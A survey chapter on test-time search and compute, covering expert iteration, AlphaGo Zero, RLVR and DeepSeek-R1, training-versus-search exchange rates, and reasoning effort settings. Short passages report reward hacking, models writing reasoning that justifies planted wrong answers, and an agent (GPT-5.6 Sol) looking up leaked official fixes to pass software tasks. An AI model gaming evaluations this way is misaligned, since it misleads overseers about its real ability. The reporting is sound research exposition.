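Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this loop expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move immediately, and the "expert" is a slower tree search. One round works like this:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a collection of positions.
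2. The expert searches from each position to find a good move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Without looking any moves ahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search. They then used the network to guide the search, which halved its speed. At 10,000 simulations per move each, the guided search won 97% of its games against the original. Doubling the simulations without the network gave a win rate of only 56%.

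What the network copied also affected how well it played. One version learned only which move the search chose, while another learned how the search had divided its visits among the moves. They predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the version that learned the visits was about 50 Elo points stronger, a lead that means winning about 57% of games. When two moves are almost equally good, the visits split almost evenly, so training on the visits puts less weight on telling them apart and more on decisions that affect the result.

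The loop keeps working as long as the search plays better than the network guiding it and the next network can copy much of the improvement. In Hex, later networks playing without search beat earlier versions of the search. The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 simulations per move. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009.

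### AlphaGo Zero, with and without search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues independently developed the same loop for Go in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) described as "its own teacher", started from random play and used no human games.

For each position, one network outputs a probability p(a) for every move a and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 to 1. A tree search with 1,600 simulations then produces improved move probabilities π(a), based on how often it visited each move. When the game ends, the result z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

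(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a)

The first term makes the network better at predicting the winner, and the second brings its immediate move probabilities closer to those the search produced. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days and tested it with and without search. When it played its most probable move without searching, it had an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. The network alone was almost as strong as the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. But search still added a great deal. On the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win only about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

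Go suits this method because the rules are exact, every finished game has a clear winner, and the program can return to any position. As described earlier, DeepSeek couldn't get a similar cycle of tree search and training to keep improving a language model. Simpler kinds of search have been easier to train into language models.

### Training on the winners of best-of-N

Best-of-N can replace the tree search as the expert. The simplest method draws N answers to many prompts and fine-tunes the model on the winners. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, improved on this by repeatedly training the model towards the best of two, so that the effective N keeps growing, as at the support desk. Their method compares the model with an "anchor", a copy of it that changes more slowly:

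1. Write one reply with the current model and two with the anchor.
2. Score all three with a reward model.
3. Make the better of the anchor's two replies more probable.
4. If the model's own reply scored below both of the anchor's, make it less probable.
5. Move the anchor's weights slightly towards the model's.

Steps 3 and 4 correct different faults. Imitating the winning replies teaches the model to produce the full range of replies that best-of-N might return, but it can leave some probability on poor ones. Penalising the model's own poor replies removes that probability, but if used alone it can make the model repeat a few safe answers.

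On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the method earned more reward for a given KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train the Gemma 1.1 models. Because the reward was a reward model's score, the higher reward could still reflect over-optimisation. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their method is less prone to exploiting the reward model because it uses only the order of the scores.

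A model trained to imitate a planning method can also perform worse than the method itself. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that best-of-N worked best in tests on summarisation and controlled text generation. A model trained to imitate it came closest, ahead of one trained by standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The imitating model needs only one sample per question, so a small loss in quality may be worth accepting.

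### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek applied it directly to a base model, without first showing the model any worked solutions. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, came from this procedure:

1. Take a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with tests.
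2. Have the model write 16 answers, sampling at temperature 1.
3. Give each answer a reward for being correct and another for keeping its reasoning and final answer in marked sections.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. Adjust the weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. A cap on each change and a small KL penalty keep the training stable.
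6. Repeat with new questions.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all are in the right format, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

Raschka (2026) explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the reward depends only on the final answer and the format, not on the reasoning in between. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. Useful steps gain probability over time because they appear more often in correct answers.

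Long reasoning can emerge even when nobody asks for it, because it leads to more correct answers. Suppose a model's first attempt is right 40% of the time. Sometimes the model also rereads its work, notices 80% of its wrong attempts and retries those once, with the same 40% chance of success. Answers that include rereading are then right 59% of the time, so training makes rereading more common.

DeepSeek observed roughly this when training R1-Zero. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers to the training questions grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one stage, its use of the word "wait" rose sharply.

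A model trained in this way does a kind of search when it answers a question. It proposes an approach, evaluates its progress and sometimes backtracks. In tree search, a separate program chooses which branches to explore, but here the model both chooses and evaluates them. It can therefore use thousands of tokens refining an answer based on a misconception it can't detect.

The final R1 model needed more than correctness rewards, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek started over with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly reduced performance. For general requests, which no program could check, it used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on their scores risked reward hacking.

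### Tree search outside the model and inside its text

RLVR rewards whatever reasoning leads to a correct answer, but developers can also teach a model to write out a particular search algorithm. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), and also ran a search outside the model.

One model with 2.7 billion parameters was trained on text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, it lists the legal moves and estimates each one's chance of winning. It can also work out the position that follows a move. For chess, it learned its estimates from Stockfish, a leading chess program.

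In the external version, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model for moves, positions and estimates. Except in Hex, the search doesn't need a game engine to supply the rules. The chess results were:

| Player | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 2,923 |
| With 100 simulations per move | 2,988 |
| With 250 | 3,088 |
| With 500 | 3,131 |
| With 1,000 | 3,157 |
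| With 2,000 | 3,209 |
| Stockfish at its highest level in the test | 3,474 |

The ratings come from games against Stockfish, whose own ratings are for fast games that the searching model would be too slow to play. The model's ratings are therefore more reliable for comparing these players with each other than for measuring their strength against people. Searching with 2,000 simulations raised the model's rating by 286 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 84% against the same model without search. AlphaGo Zero gained far more from search, though in a different game. The chess model's estimates came from Stockfish, which itself searches, so the model's first choice already reflected some lookahead.

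For the internal version, the researchers converted search trees into text and further trained the model on data that included them. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how many moves ahead to look. In one continuous text, the model writes out the positions and estimates, carries the results back to the starting position and chooses a move. In one example, it found the only winning move after looking a step further, having initially preferred another.

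The model played better when it wrote out a longer search. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, so it had learned to follow the procedure.

The study doesn't establish which version plays better with the same amount of computation. The largest internal search tested considered four moves at each position and looked two moves ahead, or about 20 positions beyond the first, while the external search used up to 2,000 simulations. The researchers also stopped the internal-search games once one side had a decisive advantage, because that model sometimes moved aimlessly in winning positions. Both versions relied on strong game engines for their training data, and Schultz and colleagues leave open how to obtain equally good estimates for ordinary conversation.

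### Does RLVR teach anything new?

A model's accuracy can rise because it has learned to solve new problems or because it more often produces solutions it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions many attempts at each problem and compared the share of problems each model solved at least once.

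The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of these benchmarks, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

A simple example with two problems shows how this can happen:

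| Model | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Average solved, 1 attempt | Average solved, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 61% |

Training makes the model far more reliable on the first problem but nearly eliminates its rare successes on the second.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K word problems that each model had solved. The base model gave at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model assigned reasonably high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that RLVR mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, while training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

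Whether an answer is within a model's reach depends on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every text some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible in practice. But someone who asks a question only once has an 11% chance of a correct answer from the base model in the example and a 40% chance from the trained one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its answers are wrong, because they all get the same reward and so have an advantage of zero. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time will get all 16 attempts wrong 85% of the time. Models trained with RLVR therefore learn least from the problems that would most extend their abilities.

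They address this by drawing up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. A teacher then provides worked solutions to just 20 of these problems, and ordinary RLVR follows. After three rounds, coverage at 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points above the base model on average, across five models and three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied new ideas, the result fits Yue and colleagues' view that outside solutions can add what RLVR alone tends not to, and it suggests that very few of these solutions are needed.

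Expert iteration partly addresses the same difficulty, since a tree search can find good moves that the network would rarely play. RLVR learns only from the model's own samples, but this limit needn't be permanent, because every improvement changes what the model samples next. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded what models could solve.

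### Borrowing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the particular choices behind the improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights, on mathematics problems using RLVR. The training raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

They then generated answers with both models at once. At each position, a program compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If they differed, it used the trained model's token, and otherwise it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (margin of error 77% to 109%).

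These few tokens have large effects because the base model continues from each one. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. About 4% of the tokens in each answer, or roughly 250, came from the trained model. The program has to run both models at every step, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a way to study the gain and don't recommend it for practical use.

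Every combined answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word, while changing nothing else, raised accuracy to 13.2%, which accounted for about a third of the gain. The tokens borrowed later in the answer added another 5.2 percentage points. When the program instead used the base model's most probable token at those later positions, accuracy was only 14.7%, so most of the later benefit came from the trained model's specific tokens.

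The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but imitating this style with a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful combined answers, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were pauses and openings. The trained model seems to have learned when a check or a change of direction is useful, which a fixed rule can't reproduce.

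Zhang and colleagues also tested whether power sampling, which favours texts the base model already considers probable, could replace the training. They used Karan and Du's settings with a limit of 8,192 tokens:

| Method, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 71.1% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 71.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Power sampling | 73.5% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
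| Trained model | 84.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Power sampling recovered about a sixth of the gain on the easier MATH-500 problems and had no consistent advantage over greedy decoding on AIME. It also made long answers less reliable. On AIME, it raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Karan and Du's power sampling had come close to reinforcement learning on MATH-500 with a different model, so the result may depend on the model and the length of the answers. But on the harder AIME problems, strengthening the base model's preferences didn't reproduce the changes made by training.

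The same experiments qualify Yue and colleagues' finding about coverage. In a larger run on the 120 problems, the results were:

| Method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's advantage disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination is almost as accurate as the trained model with one attempt and solves more problems than it with many. Its lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance. A mixture that took 92% of its answers whole from the trained model and the rest from the base model reached only 61.5%, so the improvement came from combining the models within each answer.

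A model can therefore gain RLVR's better choices without losing as much variety. The experiment doesn't prove that the trained model can find solutions the base model never could. For these small models, the evidence suggests that RLVR mostly teaches a model to use its existing skills at the right moments. RLVR still nearly doubled accuracy on the first attempt.

### Planning without written steps

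A model can also prepare for a later word without writing anything about it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit planning. It is narrower than choosing an answer for its consequences, because the model only has to represent a word it is likely to write later and choose the words before it to fit.

The idea came from an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line about a man who had to grab a carrot, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with "rabbit" before the second line began, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the middle of the line to suit the new ending.

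Maar and colleagues tested this on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. To change a planned rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged a model's internal activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with "light" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sing". They then added 1.5 times the difference to the activity at one position at the end of the first line and let the model write the second line normally.

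Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one before. To check whether the words in between had changed too, the researchers removed the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the final word again. It chose a word with the new rhyme much more often than chance would predict, so the words in between had also changed to fit that rhyme.

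The researchers found the same pattern in answers to questions. "Eye" needs the article "an", while "heart" needs "a". When they changed the models' internal activity at the end of a question to favour "heart", the models used "a" more often and "an" less often. The article comes before the noun, so the models must have had some information about their answers before writing them. The effect appeared in all 23 models and was generally stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

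These plans cover a single word or rhyme a few tokens ahead, which is much easier than planning a proof. But the base versions of the models, trained only to predict text, made such plans too, so this kind of planning doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Maar and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning to justify it. A model's written reasoning may therefore leave out part of how it reached an answer.

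### Training on the question itself

The training described so far happens before the model receives the question. Some newer methods adjust the weights afterwards, using the question itself. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes one such method, TTT-Discover, which works on a single problem whose solutions a program can score, such as making a piece of code run faster. The model proposes solutions, the program scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights before the model proposes more. The system also reuses promising solutions as starting points.

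AlphaEvolve searches in a similar way to TTT-Discover but leaves the language model's weights unchanged. TTT-Discover updates the weights, so the model can become more likely to try a useful approach even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, but here the user needs only one excellent solution. Suppose one approach always scores 5, while another has a 1% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 0. Training for the average score would favour the safe approach. But in 500 attempts, the risky approach has a 99.3% chance of scoring 10 at least once, and the program can keep that solution. TTT-Discover therefore gives extra weight to the highest scores. This would be a bad way to train the support desk's model, because every failed attempt there reaches a customer.

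By the definitions used here, this is test-time computation because it happens after the question is given. It changes the weights, as training does, but the computation is used for one problem instead of many. If the scoring program has a flaw, the weights can adapt to exploit it. Engineers can discard those weights once the problem is finished, so that the damage is confined to that problem's solution.

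## How much training a given amount of search replaces

A developer who wants better answers can use more compute for training or for answering each question. The exchange rate between the two is the amount of extra test-time compute that makes up for a given cut in training. To measure it, researchers take models with different amounts of training and find how much test-time compute each one needs to reach the same score, say 70% on a set of problems. On a chart of training against test-time compute, these combinations form an equal-performance curve, and its slope gives the exchange rate.

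Researchers usually count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A model with N weights uses about 2N FLOPs to generate a token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training takes about 6N FLOPs per token, with about 2N to compute the probabilities and roughly 4N to work out how to change the weights.

### Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training a given amount of search replaces in Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, which alternates search and training much as AlphaGo Zero does. Snapshots from the training runs then played each other to establish their Elo ratings.

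During training, each search covered 64 positions. Jones then tested snapshots for the 9 × 9 board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions, and found which combinations of training and search gave the same rating. With ten times as much training, a snapshot needed only about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to reach the same rating, down to the minimum search of a single position. The relationship was a straight line on logarithmic scales, so with 100 times as much training, a snapshot needed about 1/225 as much.

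The two multipliers are similar, but they apply to very different amounts of compute. The largest training runs on this board used about 10¹⁷ operations and improved play in every later game, while a search improves only one move. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and suggests that it does because a search has to find a good answer for only one position.

Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games, over the range where more training still helped. The win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. Best-of-N works the same way, so training may add something like a larger pool of strategies to choose from. Jones treats the matching win rates as a possible coincidence.

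### Mathematics problems of different difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a small language model with search could replace a larger one. They gave 500 competition problems to PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and to a model with about 14 times as many weights. The larger model answered once, by greedy decoding. The smaller one was trained further for the methods it used, which were either searching with a process reward model or repeatedly revising its own answers.

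They sorted the problems into five levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts, then chose the best way to spend the compute budget at each level. Easy problems gained most from revising one answer repeatedly, while harder ones often also needed some independent attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute.

For a fair comparison, both models should use the same total compute. If the larger model has M times as many weights and trains on the same text, its training and its answers both cost M times as much. The smaller model can spend the entire difference on its answers. With D₁ for the number of training tokens and D₂ for the number of tokens the larger model will write over its lifetime, the totals are equal when

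M × (6N × D₁ + 2N × D₂) = 6N × D₁ + k × 2N × D₂

where k is how many times as much compute the smaller model can use per answer. Solving for k gives

k = M + 3 × (D₁ / D₂) × (M − 1)

Snell and colleagues compared the models at three ratios of answering to training. For M = 14, the formula gives:

| Tokens written per training token | Compute for each of the small model's answers |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times a plain answer |
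| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The small model with search usually did better than the larger model on easy and medium problems, or when there were few answers to write. The larger model usually did better on the two hardest levels, or when there were many answers to write. All the search methods helped very little on the hardest problems.

Extra attempts help much less on hard problems. If the small model solves a problem 30% of the time, it has a 99.7% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is just 2.5% even with 258 attempts.

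The design favoured search in some ways. The larger model got no search, and Snell and colleagues didn't count the compute they used to estimate difficulty. They also made the model larger without giving it more training text, which isn't the most efficient way to use extra training compute. But the smaller model predated RLVR, which teaches a model to use a long answer well, so the 2024 results don't show how much training search replaces for current models.

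### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

A later paper, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reports a more extreme substitution, in which a model with one billion weights used a well-chosen search method to beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. It also reports that a model with seven billion weights beat both DeepSeek-R1 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The best method depended heavily on the model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem, so these results from carefully tuned combinations don't show how much training search replaces in general.

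Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used the published scores of many models to estimate the rate at which training compute replaces tokens at test time. Leading models in one band of training compute used about 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, while those with roughly ten times the training compute used 111,300. The essay gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is very close to what Jones found in Hex.

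The agreement is partly a coincidence, because tokens aren't the same as compute. Models with more training compute usually have more weights, so each token takes more compute to generate. If the models with ten times the training compute were three times as large, replacing that training would take only about five times the test-time compute. The models also came from different companies and dates, so training compute doesn't account for all the differences between them.

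Ruiloba Portilla found that the equal-performance curves are roughly L-shaped. More tokens can make up for a moderate cut in training, but beyond some point no number of tokens is enough. Scores levelled off as tokens increased for models from every half-year of releases. The gain from extra tokens also varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. On a test of customer service, the smaller model gained more per token.

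These rates also matter for regulation. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which developers could get around if search could easily replace training. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote the essay during a MIRI fellowship, concludes that such limits would still be useful because scores level off, but should allow for what search can add.

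### Larger models don't need fewer tokens

A larger model would be a better use of compute if it reached the answer in fewer tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for this effect in five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The models added up lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, looked up items in a list, and worked out whether a string contained an even number of ones. Each task came in lengths from 2 to 500 items, with 100 random examples of each length.

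At a given model size, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the length n:

p(n) = floor + (start − floor) × exp(−n / ν)

The number ν sets how long a problem can get before accuracy drops sharply. For addition, ν was 26.4 for the smallest model and 363.5 for the largest, and doubling the number of weights in a model multiplied ν by about 1.6. Correct answers to longer problems took more tokens, but Laber and colleagues found little evidence that larger models used fewer tokens than smaller ones.

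So an answer from the largest model costs about 47 times as much compute as one from the smallest. For the same compute, the smallest can make 46 attempts. If accuracy starts at 100% and falls towards zero, and a perfect check picks out any correct answer, the measured values of ν give:

| Numbers to add | Largest model, 1 attempt | Smallest model, 1 attempt | Smallest model, 46 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
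| 50 | 87% | 15% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 76% | 2.3% | 65% |
| 200 | 58% | 0.05% | 2.3% |

With 50 numbers, repeated sampling from the smallest model is the better use of compute. With 200, the smallest model would need about 1,700 attempts to match the largest, or 36 times as much compute. This calculation treats attempts as independent, and real selection is worse than a perfect check, so the larger model would probably become the better choice with fewer numbers than calculated.

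### Choosing a model with search in mind

Developers who know how much search a model will do can account for it before training. A common guideline, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to use about 20 training tokens per weight. This gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to answer questions.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of sampled answers, k, to the formula behind this guideline:

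loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other constants come from experiments. The loss is the negative logarithm of pass@k, so it falls as coverage rises. With a fixed compute budget C for answering, the number of samples k is C/(2N), so halving the model's size doubles the number of samples. A budget of 140 billion operations per token allows one sample from a model with 70 billion weights, or 70 samples from a model with one billion.

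Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per weight. They then trained some models this way, and these did better than models that followed the Chinchilla guideline, even after fine-tuning. But all of the models had fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks were simple. Because they measured coverage, the result also assumes that the system can recognise a correct answer.

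### The break-even number of queries

An exchange rate doesn't determine which option is cheaper, because that also depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose a small model with search and a larger model without it give equally good answers. The larger model becomes cheaper once it has answered enough questions to repay its extra training:

break-even queries = extra training cost / (cost of a searched answer − cost of the larger model's answer)

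Suppose training a larger model costs an extra $9 million, and each answer costs $0.01 from the larger model or $0.10 from a smaller model using search. The larger model saves $0.09 per query, so it recovers the extra training cost after 100 million queries.

| Queries | Small model with search | Larger model, with its extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1 million | $9.1 million |
| 100 million | $10 million | $10 million |
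| 1 billion | $100 million | $19 million |

For a problem that needs solving only once, such as proving a theorem, a search costing up to $9 million would be cheaper than training the larger model. A support desk that answers the same kinds of question every day has more reason to pay for training.

Searching only when necessary raises the break-even point. If the small model can answer four out of five questions directly for $0.01 each and searches on the rest, its average cost is $0.028 per question and the company breaks even after 500 million queries. Falling prices also raise it. If the cost of both kinds of answer halves just after the company has paid for the training, it breaks even after 200 million queries instead of 100 million.

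The larger model also has to stay in use long enough to break even. If a better one replaces it after six months, it has to answer about 550,000 queries a day to do so. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, so a company can't count on many years of savings.

### Gains beyond the compute used in training

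The break-even calculation assumes that search can match the larger model. For a reasoning model, that may depend on how much compute it used on each task during training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) considers a model that wrote at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task in training. Its performance might stop improving at 100,000 tokens, or it might still be improving at a million. Tillman calls improvement beyond the training maximum "compute extrapolation".

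One unusually long training task shouldn't change the result, since a model learns little from a single task. Tillman therefore sets the limit at the amount N for which 99% of the training compute went to tasks using no more than N each. Two measures then describe what happens beyond N:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving.
- The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain one would expect from the earlier trend.

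If f is a curve fitted to the scores at or below N, the slope at a larger amount of compute C is

p = (score at C − f(N)) / (f(C) − f(N))

Suppose a model scores 50% at N = 100,000 tokens and had been gaining 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens. The trend predicts 60% at a million tokens. If the model actually scores 55%, it has made half the predicted gain, so the slope is 0.5. If it stops improving at two million tokens, which is 20 times N, the ceiling is 20.

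Years ago, game-playing programs could already benefit from more search at test time than they had used in training. Jones's Hex players trained with searches of 64 positions, and larger searches could still improve their play substantially. A separate program ran those searches, whereas a reasoning model has to learn how to use a longer text.

Tillman believes that o1 and R1 stopped improving near their training limits, and that companies began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Ruiloba Portilla's data fit this account, since the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew from one half-year to the next. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a time limit or a cap on turns can also produce a plateau, even when the model could have used more compute. R1 also gained from a majority vote over 64 answers,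 so any limit applied to its reasoning within one answer, not to every use of test-time compute.

There is better evidence that recent models can benefit from very large budgets. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents increasing numbers of tokens for each task. It found that about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and that the latest models were still improving beyond 100 million. No model completed a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million tokens.

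These results don't prove that the models went beyond their training, because outsiders don't know N. A model that is still improving at 100 million tokens may have trained on tasks of that length. Companies could settle the question by publishing how much compute their training tasks used.

Extrapolation probably also depends on the type of task. Tillman expects higher ceilings where a model can easily recognise small improvements, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. AISI found that every model's performance on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, levelled off within its usual budget.

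### Effort settings and parallel agents

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published one chart of accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute and another of accuracy against compute per question, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Current products let customers choose both the model and the effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, came in three sizes with five or six effort settings each. Its Ultra setting splits the work among four subagents. Raschka expects Ultra to perform about as well as the Max setting but finish sooner, so parallel agents can save time even when they don't improve the answer.

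More effort doesn't always lead to a better result. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on mathematics, science questions and two kinds of agent task. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks overall but failed some they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 terminal tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight it had solved before. The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting. In a follow-up with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so they don't show that extra effort made any particular task harder.

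The extra cost is easier to establish. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. For one model, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest on such easy tasks. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money, because agents sometimes took many more steps to compensate.

Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from finding leaked answers. The software tasks came with a project history that could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

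Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only if the answer fails a check. This did at least as well as always using the highest effort, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. If the check is reliable, this approach can hardly do worse, because it still tries the highest effort whenever the lowest fails. Without a reliable check, a customer who gets a good answer can't tell whether a lower effort would have been enough.

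Tests of newer models give similarly mixed results. On *CaveBench* (2026), which asks models to work out physical processes from images, OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while a Gemini model fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. On *Bench the Weights* (2026), where agents look for faults in neural networks, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low effort, 35% at medium and 50% at extra high, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 12% at low effort to 24% at extra high. Some of these differences are probably noise, but a customer with a new kind of task would be wise to try several effort settings.

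### Reporting the compute behind a score

If performance depends on compute, a score measured at one budget can give the wrong ranking. Suppose model A scores 40% with $1 of compute per task and 50% with $100, while model B scores 30% and 70%. A is better for everyday work on a small budget and B is better for difficult problems on a large one, but a test at $1 would show only A's lead.

For this reason, Noam Brown argues in the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that benchmarks should report curves of performance against compute. Brown also wants companies to account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, the rules for deciding which dangerous abilities require extra safeguards. A test with a small compute budget can miss abilities that a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

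AISI's measurements show that a small token budget can greatly understate what a model can do. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For current frontier models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

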